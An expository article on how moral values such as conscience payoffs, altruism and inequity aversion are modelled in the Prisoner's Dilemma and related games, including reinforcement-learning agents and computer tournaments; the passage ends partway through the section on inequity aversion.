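# Moral values in game-theoretic models of learning agents

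## The Prisoner's Dilemma and agents that learn to play it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and the numerical payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In the simplest models, players care only about their own payoffs. People playing for money in laboratories cooperate more often than these models predict, and some economists, philosophers and computer scientists have responded by adding a moral value to what a player seeks. This value may take the form of a reward for acting well, a concern for what others receive, a rule, or a consideration of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Some of these researchers work out mathematically what such a player would do. Others build learning agents, programs that adjust their choices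 according to the rewards earlier choices brought, and observe what behavior they settle into. Much of this work starts from one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The payoffs and the equilibrium

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, usually get credit for discovering the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence; if both stay silent, both serve a short one. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

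The table below replaces prison terms with points, so that more is better. The row player's points come first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

T, the temptation, is the payoff a player gets for defecting on a cooperator (5). R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 standard in the 1980s. They also satisfy 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), a condition many authors add so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.

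Defecting is the dominant action, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 against a cooperator, where cooperating would earn 3, and 1 against a defector, where cooperating would earn 0. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting and 3p from cooperating. The difference is 1 + p, which is positive for every p.

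A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only one in the table is mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperation loses 1 point. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 points by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 point by defecting. The dilemma is that both players get 1 point at the equilibrium, when they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

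### Two neighbouring games

Two gaps in the payoffs push a player towards defection. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) calls them greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T > R), and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Removing either produces a different game, and the table gives the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used for all three games.

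| Game | Order of payoffs | T, R, P, S | Motive to defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 2, 1 | greed and fear | both defect |
| Chicken, or Volunteer's Dilemma | T > R > S > P | 5, 4, 1, 2 | greed | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 5 for R; 4, 2, 1 for T, P, S | fear | both cooperate, or both defect |

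In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if both go straight, so the best reply is the opposite of the other's action. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so the best reply is to do the same as the other. With the payoffs in the table, a player in Chicken does better by cooperating when the other is less than 50% likely to cooperate, and a player in the Stag Hunt does better by cooperating when the other is more than 50% likely to.

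These games matter for moral values because a moral concern changes the payoffs a player acts on. A concern strong enough to remove the greed but not the fear turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where players cooperate if they trust each other to do the same. Removing only the fear produces Chicken, where one player can still exploit the other at equilibrium. Removing both makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

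### Repetition gives selfish players a reason to cooperate

So far the players have met only once. If they meet again, each can punish the other later for defecting now. This doesn't work if both know which round is the last. Both will defect in that round, since nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before then can't affect what follows, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

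Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability γ of another. (Discounting each later round's payoff by a factor γ gives the same mathematics.) Let the other player follow a strategy called Grim: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Cooperating with Grim brings 3 points every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting brings 5 once and then 1 per round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

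3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, that is, when γ ≥ 1/2.

In terms of the payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Two purely selfish players who expect to meet again with a probability above one half can therefore cooperate indefinitely, because each one's threat deters the other. They can also defect indefinitely, since always defecting is a best reply to a player who always defects. The folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in equilibrium.

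Experiments support part of this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants who played several repeated games in succession. By their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the opening round where selfish players could sustain cooperation, compared with 14% where they could not. About half of the participants therefore defected even though a cooperative equilibrium existed. One reason may be doubt about the other player's strategy. If the other player is as likely to be an unconditional defector as a Grim player, the threshold for cooperation in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

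Cooperation alone does not prove a moral motive. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, looked for such a motive directly. Their 278 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of another round and some random errors in carrying out moves, and then decided how much of $6 to give to a stranger who could do nothing in return. Giving more to the stranger was associated with cooperation in the one version of the game where selfish players had no cooperative equilibrium, but not in the three versions where they had one. Moral preferences are therefore easier to isolate in a game with no future rounds, or one in which future rounds are worth too little to deter defection.

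### How a learning agent plays

An equilibrium is a resting point, and its definition leaves open how anyone gets there. Learning agents supply one account. Many of them use Q-learning, a rule that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the situation, or state, is usually the pair of moves from the previous round. Write CD for "the agent cooperated and the other defected", and likewise CC, DC and DD. Four states and two actions make eight estimates, each written Q(state, action). After every round the agent revises one of them:

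Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, and r is the reward that followed. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the higher of the agent's two current estimates there, which it uses as its estimate of future reward. The discount factor γ sets how much that future reward counts. The bracket is the error, the difference between what the agent has just found and what it had estimated. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error the agent corrects. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random so that it keeps trying both.

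In this example, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, all eight estimates start at 0, and both players cooperated in the previous round. The other player cooperates in each of the next three rounds, while the agent cooperates twice and then happens to try defecting.

| Round | Move | r | Best estimate in next state | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3 | 0 (in CC) | Q(CC, C) = 0 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 1.5 |
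| 2 | C | 3 | 1.5 (in CC) | Q(CC, C) = 1.5 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.5) = 2.925 |
| 3 | D | 5 | 0 (in DC) | Q(CC, D) = 0 + 0.5 × (5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 2.5 |

The next time the agent is in CC, it will favour cooperating, by 2.925 to 2.5. If it had defected one round earlier, the estimates would have been 1.5 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, and it would have favoured defecting. Both current estimates are far below the true long-run values against a Grim player, which are 30 for cooperating from CC and 14 for defecting. The estimate for defecting leaves out retaliation because the agent has never been in state DC before and its estimates there are still 0.

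With enough practice such errors disappear, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its surroundings stay the same. A second learner breaks the latter condition. Suppose one agent learns that defecting from CC brings 5. Its partner, now receiving 0, learns to defect in reply, so the first agent's estimate is out of date. The first agent relearns, its partner responds to the change, and so on. The pair may settle on an equilibrium, but the guarantee for a single learner no longer applies.

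Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, made the problem tractable by letting the agents take turns: one learns while the other's strategy stays fixed, then they swap. They checked all 16 strategies that respond to the last round without randomising and found three that can be best replies to themselves from every state. Always defecting qualifies for any γ, and Grim qualifies when γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is again one half in the running example. The third, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, repeats its move after receiving T or R and changes it after P or S. It requires γ above (T − R)/(R − P), which equals 1 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so it cannot qualify in this game. Tit for Tat, which copies the other's last move, fails in general because after a single defection two copies of it keep alternating between exploiting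 and being exploited.

A Q-learner can miss the best reply even against a fixed opponent. In one of Usui and Ueda's simulations, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.2, the best reply to Grim is to defect immediately, but the agent learned to cooperate. Its first defection ended mutual cooperation permanently, so it could update its estimate of the value of defecting from CC only once. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.2, that update raised the estimate from 0 to 1.2, when the true value was 6.25. When the researchers made the Grim player err 1% of the time, the state CC recurred and the agent learned the best reply. Cooperation between learning agents can therefore result from too little exploration as well as from deterrence, so a study of moral agents needs a comparison with selfish agents trained in the same way, which Tennant and colleagues include.

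### Material payoff and utility

The r in the update rule need not be the points in the table. Tennant and colleagues train their selfish agents on the points and their moral agents on a separate number computed from an ethical criterion. Models without learning make a similar distinction between material payoff and utility. A player's material payoff is what they receive by the rules of the game, such as points or money, before any moral concern counts. Their utility is what they maximise in the model, and it may combine material payoff with such a concern. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, describes players who choose according to their utility but receive the material payoff. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls the rules and their material consequences a "game protocol", which becomes a game only once the players' preferences are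 added.

Some game theorists object that this moral solution replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different game. Payoffs are usually understood to cover everything a player cares about. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, calls them total subjective comparative evaluations. Someone who cooperates out of kindness must prefer the outcome of cooperating, all things considered, so their payoffs never satisfied T > R > P > S. The economist Ken Binmore, who has pressed this objection hardest, defines payoffs by players' choices, so anyone who cooperates thereby shows that they were not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

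Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts that payoffs should include all motives but rejects the claim that choices in a game define the payoffs. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because that would mean choosing for the other player too. The payoff table still ranks these two outcomes, so the ranking must come from something other than choices made in the game.

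The rest of the objection is correct, but the models can accommodate it. A moral player in a material Prisoner's Dilemma may well be in a Stag Hunt or in Chicken once the payoffs are written as utilities. This would be an empty redescription if the modeller could choose the utilities after seeing the player's choices. But the experimenter fixes the material payoffs in advance and can change them, and a moral utility is a formula that converts any material payoffs into utilities. If a model explains someone's cooperation in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game by a fixed bonus for cooperating, the bonus must be at least the gain from defecting, which is 1 + p, where p is the probability the player assigns to the other cooperating. The bonus is therefore at least 1. If the experimenter then lowers T to 4, the gain from defecting is exactly 1 whatever the player expects of the other. The model then implies that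 this person will not strictly prefer to defect, so it is wrong if they reliably do.

Binmore's more practical complaint, which Lehtinen quotes, is that fitted utilities tend to fail this kind of test. People change how they play the one-shot game as they gain experience, so a formula fitted to beginners will mispredict the same people later, and it may do worse still in other games. Whether he is right is an empirical question, but the data are hard to interpret because, as Weibull points out, an experiment always tests several assumptions together: what the players want, whether they act on it, and what they know about each other. In his example, one person proposes to split a sum 50/50 or 90/10, and the other may reject the 90/10 split, leaving both with nothing. Offering half refutes the theory only if responders prefer a tenth of the sum to nothing. If responders would rather have nothing,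 and proposers know it, offering half is the equilibrium. Lehtinen concludes that an experiment that assumes equilibrium in order to infer what people want cannot also test whether they play equilibrium.

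## Adding a moral payoff to the Prisoner's Dilemma

One way to build a moral utility is to represent conscience in a separate payoff table. *Multi-games and a double game extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Edalat, Ghoroghi and Sakellariou, 2012) does this with a double game, in which each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting, and the choice counts in two games. One is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The other, the social game, gives a player a payoff of M for cooperating and a smaller payoff of M′ for defecting, whatever the other player does. Edalat and colleagues interpret M as a good conscience and M′ as a guilty one, and assume that a society's moral norms determine both values.

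Each player also has a social coefficient λ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the social game. The player's utility is

(1 − λ) × material payoff + λ × social payoff.

A player cares only about points when λ = 0 and only about the moral payoff when λ = 1. The table shows the utility of each choice under Edalat and colleagues' assumption that M′ equals S.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
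|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (1 − λ)R + λM | (1 − λ)S + λM |
| **Defect** | (1 − λ)T + λS | (1 − λ)P + λS |

### The values of M and M′

Edalat and colleagues set M′ equal to S, the lowest payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that a player who puts a high weight on morality and then defects does badly. They place M below R and above the midpoint of R and P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, M therefore lies between 2 and 3, and they use 2.5.

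Most of their reasons concern what a player would gain by choosing one coefficient over another. If M were as high as T, a player could always get the best available payoff by setting λ to 1 and cooperating, and there would be no dilemma. If M were no higher than P, nobody would have a reason to choose a high coefficient and cooperate. They keep M below R because moral decisions do not usually bring high material benefits, and above the midpoint of R and P to intensify the dilemma.

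These arguments make less sense if λ is a fixed trait. Someone with λ = 0.1 still faces a dilemma when M is 5, because the moral payoff adds only 0.5 to the utility of cooperating while the points add at least 0.9 to the utility of defecting. The restrictions on M matter mainly because Edalat and colleagues later let players adjust their own coefficients.

### Two cooperation thresholds

A cooperation threshold is the smallest weight on a moral concern at which cooperating is the best reply to a given action of the other player. The double game has one threshold for each action. Against a defector, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

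(1 − λ)S + λM ≥ (1 − λ)P + λS.

Collecting the moral terms on the left and the material terms on the right gives

λ(M − S) ≥ (1 − λ)(P − S), that is, λ ≥ (P − S)/(M + P − 2S).

Against a cooperator, the material gain from defecting is T − R instead of P − S, so the condition becomes

λ(M − S) ≥ (1 − λ)(T − R), that is, λ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S + M − R).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and M = 2.5, the thresholds for cooperating are 1/3.5 (about 0.29) against a defector and 2/4.5 (about 0.44) against a cooperator. An agent must give morality more weight to cooperate with a cooperator because defecting gains it 2 points there, compared with 1 point against a defector.

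If a player's coefficient λ stays the same, the double game is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus for cooperating, as some researchers do directly with Q-learners. Dividing every utility by 1 − λ leaves the material payoffs plus a bonus of λ(M − S)/(1 − λ) for cooperating, without changing which action is better. With S = 0, the bonus is 2.5 points both when λ = 0.5 and M = 2.5 and when λ = 1/3 and M = 5. An observer therefore cannot tell from a player's choices whether they care a lot about a modest moral reward or a little about a large one.

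### Which game the players end up in

The two thresholds divide the possible coefficients into three ranges. The table gives one example from each, for two players with the same coefficient.

| λ | Utility against a cooperator: cooperate, defect | Utility against a defector: cooperate, defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9, 4.0 | 0.5, 0.8 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.4 | 2.8, 3.0 | 1.0, 0.6 | Chicken |
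| 0.6 | 2.7, 2.0 | 1.5, 0.4 | Cooperation is dominant |

When T − R is larger than P − S, raising λ makes cooperation the better reply to a defector before it makes it the better reply to a cooperator. Players with λ between these two thresholds are in Chicken. When P − S is larger, the order reverses and players between the thresholds are in a Stag Hunt. For example, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 and M = 3.5, the threshold is about 0.22 against a cooperator and 0.36 against a defector. If P − S equals T − R, as in the 4, 3, 2, 1 game of Tennant and colleagues, the thresholds coincide and there is no middle range.

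The two players can have different coefficients. In the next table, "low" means below both thresholds, "middle" means between them and "high" means above both. The entries are the equilibria in which neither player randomises, when the players know each other's coefficients.

| Coefficients | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 5, 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | Both defect | Both defect |
| Low and middle | Low defects, middle cooperates | Both defect |
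| Low and high | Low defects, high cooperates | Low defects, high cooperates |
| Middle and middle | One defects, the other cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Middle and high | Middle defects, high cooperates | Both cooperate |
| High and high | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a player with moderate moral concern can be exploited but is still not trustworthy. A player with λ = 0.4 cooperates with a selfish player, gaining 1.0 in utility but no points, and defects on a player with λ = 0.6. Mutual cooperation requires both coefficients to be at least 0.44. In the 5, 4, 2, 0 game, a player in the middle range can cooperate with more moral partners and still defect against selfish ones. Exploitation, in which one player defects while the other cooperates, then occurs only when one player has a low coefficient and the other a high one. The benefit of moderate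 moral concern therefore depends on whether greed or fear is the larger motive in the material game.

### Rewarding outcomes instead of actions

The second game could reward something other than cooperating. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) defines an "altruistic extension" of any game, in which a player's utility is (1 − α) times their own payoff plus α times the social welfare. If welfare is the sum of all payoffs, this is a double game whose second game gives every player that sum. With two players, each player's utility simplifies to their own payoff plus α times the other's.

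Edalat and colleagues are wrong to write that their model reduces to the altruistic extension when both players have the same M and M′. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the players' points add up to 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. In the altruistic extension, cooperating therefore raises the social payoff by 3 against a defector but by only 1 against a cooperator. In the social game, it raises the social payoff by M − M′ in both cases, so no choice of M and M′ makes the two models the same. Both are special cases of the general double game, in which the second table can contain any payoffs. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban (2018), in *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games*, come closer to this view by objecting that the altruistic extension cannot give different actions different social values.

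The difference matters because players who care about total welfare do not always reach better equilibria. Chen and colleagues study, among other cases, games in which the cost of using a resource such as a road rises in proportion to the number of users. The total cost at equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the minimum when players are selfish and up to 3 times when they are fully altruistic. An altruistic driver may stay on a congested route because switching alone would slow down others, even though everyone would benefit if several drivers switched together.

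### When players don't know each other's coefficients

People rarely know how much a stranger cares about acting well. Edalat and colleagues therefore also analyse the double game as a Bayesian game, in which each player knows their own coefficient but only the probability distribution of the other's. A strategy then specifies an action for every coefficient the player might have.

What a player needs to know is the probability p that the other will cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 1 + p points on average, so with M = 2.5 a player cooperates when

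2.5λ ≥ (1 − λ)(1 + p), that is, when λ ≥ (1 + p)/(3.5 + p).

The right-hand side rises from 0.29 at p = 0 to 0.44 at p = 1. Players outside this range have a dominant action, so they can ignore the distribution. In the first example of Edalat and colleagues, the possible coefficients are 0, 0.29, 0.44 and 1. Defecting at the lower two values and cooperating at the upper two is an equilibrium for every distribution. A player at 0.29 is indifferent against a defector and prefers to defect against a cooperator, so defecting is never worse. Similarly, a player at 0.44 never does worse by cooperating.

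The second example adds the midpoint between the thresholds, about 0.37. A player at the midpoint cooperates only if they believe the other player's probability of cooperating, p, is at most 0.4375. If all five coefficients are equally likely and one player would defect at the midpoint, that player's overall probability of cooperating is 2/5, which is low enough for the other to cooperate at the midpoint. The other's probability of cooperating is then 3/5, which is high enough for the first player to defect. In this stable equilibrium, two players with the same coefficients and the same information behave differently.

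The asymmetry disappears when coefficients can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibria for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types* (2025) proves that the double game then has exactly one equilibrium without randomising, in which both players cooperate above the same cut-off. If the cut-off is c, the probability that the other cooperates is 1 − c. Putting this into the condition above gives

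c = (2 − c)/(4.5 − c), or c² − 5.5c + 2 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.39. About 61% of players cooperate. Both players cooperate in 37% of pairs, both defect in 15%, and one exploits the other in the remaining 48%. Defectors earn 3.4 points on average and cooperators 1.8.

The same paper applies the model to two companies that could each build on a controversial site. Building helps a company's market share but hurts its reputation. The market payoffs are 9, 5, 2 and 0, and staying away earns 4 in reputation. Each company builds unless reputation carries at least about 44% of the weight in its decision.

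### A tournament with adjustable coefficients

To study repeated play, Edalat and colleagues ran a computer tournament in which every strategy played 200 rounds against every other strategy and against itself. A strategy was a program that chose an action and a social coefficient. The coefficient could be 0, 0.29, 0.37, 0.44 or 1, and it could move by at most one step per round. Edalat and colleagues let it change because people's values change with experience, and limited the steps because such changes are usually gradual. A strategy's score was the sum of its utilities, each calculated with its coefficient in that round.

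SEG, a strategy that Edalat and colleagues designed, won. It starts with a coefficient of 0 and plays the equilibrium action for the current coefficients, defecting when there are several equilibria. It raises its coefficient whenever the other player defects, lowers it after defecting on a cooperator, and leaves it unchanged after mutual cooperation. SEG averaged 633 per match, compared with 597 for the runner-up and 504 for Tit for Tat. Two players who cooperate throughout with coefficients of 0 would get 600 each, and a player who always cooperates with a coefficient of 1 would get 500 whatever the other player does.

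Much of SEG's success comes from its matches against two simple opponents. Against a program that always cooperates, SEG keeps its coefficient at 0 and defects in every round, which earns 5 each time. Against a program that always defects, it raises its coefficient over the first few rounds and cooperates from the sixth round onwards. It then earns up to 2.5 per round from conscience, compared with the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection at a coefficient of 0. In points, however, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 5 per round. SEG also won when Edalat and colleagues changed M to 2 or 3.

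### Gao's learning agent

*Multi-Games and Bayesian Nash Equilibriums* (Ghoroghi, 2015) describes a second tournament, the Material Versus Social Payoff Tournament, in which outside researchers and university students submitted programs to compete for a charity donation. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, with M = 2.5 and M′ = 0. Matches lasted between 100 and 200 rounds, and the programs were not given the exact number, so they could not be programmed to defect in the last round. Each program kept its coefficient private, chose it from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and could change it by at most 0.2 per round. A program could not cooperate just after defecting and lowering its coefficient, or defect just after cooperating and raising it. The final score gave equal weight to a material score and a social score.

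*A Reinforcement Learning Based Strategy for the Double-Game Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gao, 2012) describes the winning entry, an agent that learns with SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), a relative of Q-learning. The two update rules differ only in how they estimate future reward. Q-learning uses the higher of the two estimates in the new state, while SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. SARSA's estimates therefore account for the reward the agent loses through its own random experiments. Gao's version also passes part of each correction back to earlier choices, and the share falls by 20% with each earlier round.

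The state is the agent's own social coefficient, which can take six values. With two actions, the agent has 12 estimates to learn, and the reward r is its utility at its current coefficient. Since 200 rounds are too few to learn these estimates from scratch, Gao starts each one at the utility the agent would expect if the other player cooperated half the time. At a coefficient of 0.6, the starting estimates are 2.1 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. At 0.4 they are nearly equal, with 1.9 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting, and at 0.2 defecting is higher, at 2.4 compared with 1.7. The agent starts at 0.6 and cooperates in the first round. It then explores by choosing at random with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 100 rounds.

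The agent learns only whether to cooperate. A fixed rule changes the agent's coefficient after every round. The next table gives this rule and the payoffs that explain it.

| Agent's move, other's move | Material payoff | Social payoff | Change in coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 2.5 | Down |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 | Down |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2.5 | Up |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 | Up |

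The coefficient falls when the other player cooperates and rises when the other player defects. Three cooperative moves lower it from 0.6 to 0, where the agent's initial estimates are 3 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating. Two defections raise it from 0.6 to 1, where only cooperating earns anything. If the estimates keep this pattern, the agent will tend to exploit cooperators and cooperate with defectors, the reverse of Tit for Tat.

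The coefficient leaves out important information about the history of play, although Gao argues that it summarises that history well enough to serve as the state. An agent's coefficient of 0.4 may have fallen from 0.6 because the other player cooperated, or risen from 0.2 because the other player defected. The agent must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot learn to reward cooperation and punish defection at that coefficient.

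Gao reports averages over 10,000 simulated tournaments. The table gives six of the ten strategies listed. Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao attributes the AE-GS and AE-GS-S strategies to Edalat and colleagues.

| Strategy | Material score | Social score | Average coefficient | Win percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's agent | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 79.9% |
| AE-GS-S | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 8.9% |
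| AE-GS | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 4.0% |
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Always Defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tit for Tat | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Gao describes the win percentage as the margin by which a strategy's score exceeded that of Tit for Tat. But the figures for all ten strategies add up to exactly 100%, so they are more likely to be the share of tournaments each strategy won.

AE-GS, AE-GS-S and Gao's agent change their moral coefficients in the same way except after mutual cooperation, when AE-GS raises its coefficient, AE-GS-S leaves it unchanged and Gao's agent lowers it. The more readily a strategy lowered its coefficient, the more often it won. AE-GS and AE-GS-S choose their actions by the same rule, so the difference between their results is easier to attribute to the coefficient. Gao's agent also learns, and its much larger lead may have come partly from learning. Gao concludes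 that, under these tournament settings, a successful strategy should be more material than socially beneficial.

### The problem with choosing one's own moral weight

Both tournaments rewarded programs for changing their conscience coefficients. Mutual cooperation earns a player 3 points and 2.5 in conscience, so a lower coefficient makes that outcome worth more. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 in conscience but no points, so a higher coefficient makes that outcome worth more. After mutual defection, however, raising the coefficient helps only if the player also switches to cooperating, which is worth more than the 1 point from mutual defection once the coefficient exceeds 0.4. Gao gives this as the reason for the last line of the rule.

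The incentive is clearest if a player in a single round can choose any coefficient λ along with an action. Utility is a weighted average of two payoffs, so the player does best by putting all the weight on whichever is larger. Cooperating with λ = 1 brings 2.5 for certain. Defecting with λ = 0 brings 1 + 4p, where p is again the probability that the other player cooperates, and this always beats cooperating with λ = 0. The player therefore does best to cooperate with λ = 1 when p is below 0.375 and to defect with λ = 0 when p is above 0.375. When both players choose this way, the equilibria without randomising have one player defecting with λ = 0 and the other cooperating with λ = 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because each player would do better by switching to λ = 0 and defecting.

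Limiting the size of each step only slows this process down. In the second tournament, a program could go from a coefficient of 1 to 0 in five rounds of a match that lasted at least 100. A fixed outside standard would remove the incentive, and Edalat and colleagues suggest one for future work, in which the material and social totals are kept separate and combined at the end with a weight set by society. The equal weighting in the second tournament was probably not such a standard, because each program's own coefficient seems to have already scaled its two scores. Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates in the first round of every match but has a social score of 0 with an average coefficient of 0. If so, the equal weighting only halved every program's own utility. Applied to the unscaled payoffs, equal weights would have made cooperating the dominant action in a single round, worth 2.75 against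 a cooperator, compared with 2.5 for defecting, and 1.25 against a defector, compared with 0.5.

Values that change with experience are realistic, as Edalat and colleagues say, but their model needs a better account of why values change. In the tournaments, the coefficient is supposed to measure how much a player cares about acting well, yet the player sets it according to what earns a higher payoff. SEG can become more moral when it plays a program that always defects and stay selfish when it plays one that always cooperates. This problem does not affect the equilibrium results for fixed coefficients, which do not depend on how players came to have those coefficients.

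Neither Edalat and colleagues nor Gao tested the model on people. Both papers compare computer programs. People wrote the entries for the second tournament, but they were trying to win under its scoring rule. Later papers on the double game cite human behaviour only as motivation, and the findings they cite fit almost any model with a moral motive. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban, for instance, mention an experiment in which female prison inmates cooperated more often than students in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

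The thresholds do give more specific predictions that an experiment could test. If P rose from 1 to 1.5 and M stayed at 2.5, the threshold against a defector would rise from 0.29 to 0.38, while the threshold against a cooperator would stay at 0.44. Cooperation should then fall among people who expect the other player to defect and stay the same among those who are sure the other player will cooperate.

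## Valuing what other players receive

In the social game of Edalat and colleagues, a player receives the same M for cooperating however much the other player gains. Many economists instead let a player's utility depend on what the others receive. An altruist wants the other player to have more points. An inequity-averse player dislikes having fewer points than the other and, usually less strongly, dislikes having more. These two motives turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into different games.

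### Altruism

An altruist's utility is

own payoff + a × other's payoff,

where a is the altruism weight. A selfish player has a = 0, and a player with a = 1 counts both payoffs equally. With two players, this is the altruistic extension that Chen and colleagues studied. The table gives the utilities in general and for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + aR = 3 + 3a | S + aT = 5a |
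| **Defect** | T + aS = 5 | P + aP = 1 + a |

Against a defector, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

S + aT ≥ P + aP, that is, a ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4.

Against a cooperator, the condition is

R + aR ≥ T + aS, that is, a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Each threshold is the number of points a player gives up for each point the other player gains. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and the other gains 4, so cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who values the other's points at least a quarter as much as their own. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and the other gains only 3, so the threshold rises to two-thirds.

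At a = 1, cooperation is dominant. It yields 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector. The threshold against a cooperator is below 1 because of the condition 2R > T + S, and the threshold against a defector is below 1 when T + S > 2P.

Two players who place the same weight a on each other's payoff are in a game of Chicken if a is between 1/4 and 2/3. At a = 0.5, a player does better by cooperating with a defector, which gives a utility of 2.5 instead of 1.5, and by defecting on a cooperator, which gives 5 instead of 4.5. If the payoffs are changed to 5, 4, 2 and 0, the thresholds swap. A player then cooperates with a cooperator when a is above 1/4 and with a defector when a is above 2/3, so two players with weights between these values are in a Stag Hunt. In either game, a player whose weight exceeds both thresholds always cooperates, so a selfish partner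 can exploit them.

### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula for inequity aversion in 1999. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − αᵢ/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players j. The weight α (unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning) applies to being behind, and β applies to being ahead. Researchers often call the two motives envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argue that α is larger than β for most people, though Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, describe the evidence as mixed.

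With two players, the formula leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection unchanged, because both players receive the same.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S − α(T − S) = −5α |
| **Defect** | T − β(T − S) = 5 − 5β | P = 1 |

Cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator when

R ≥ T − β(T − S), that is, β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) = 0.4.

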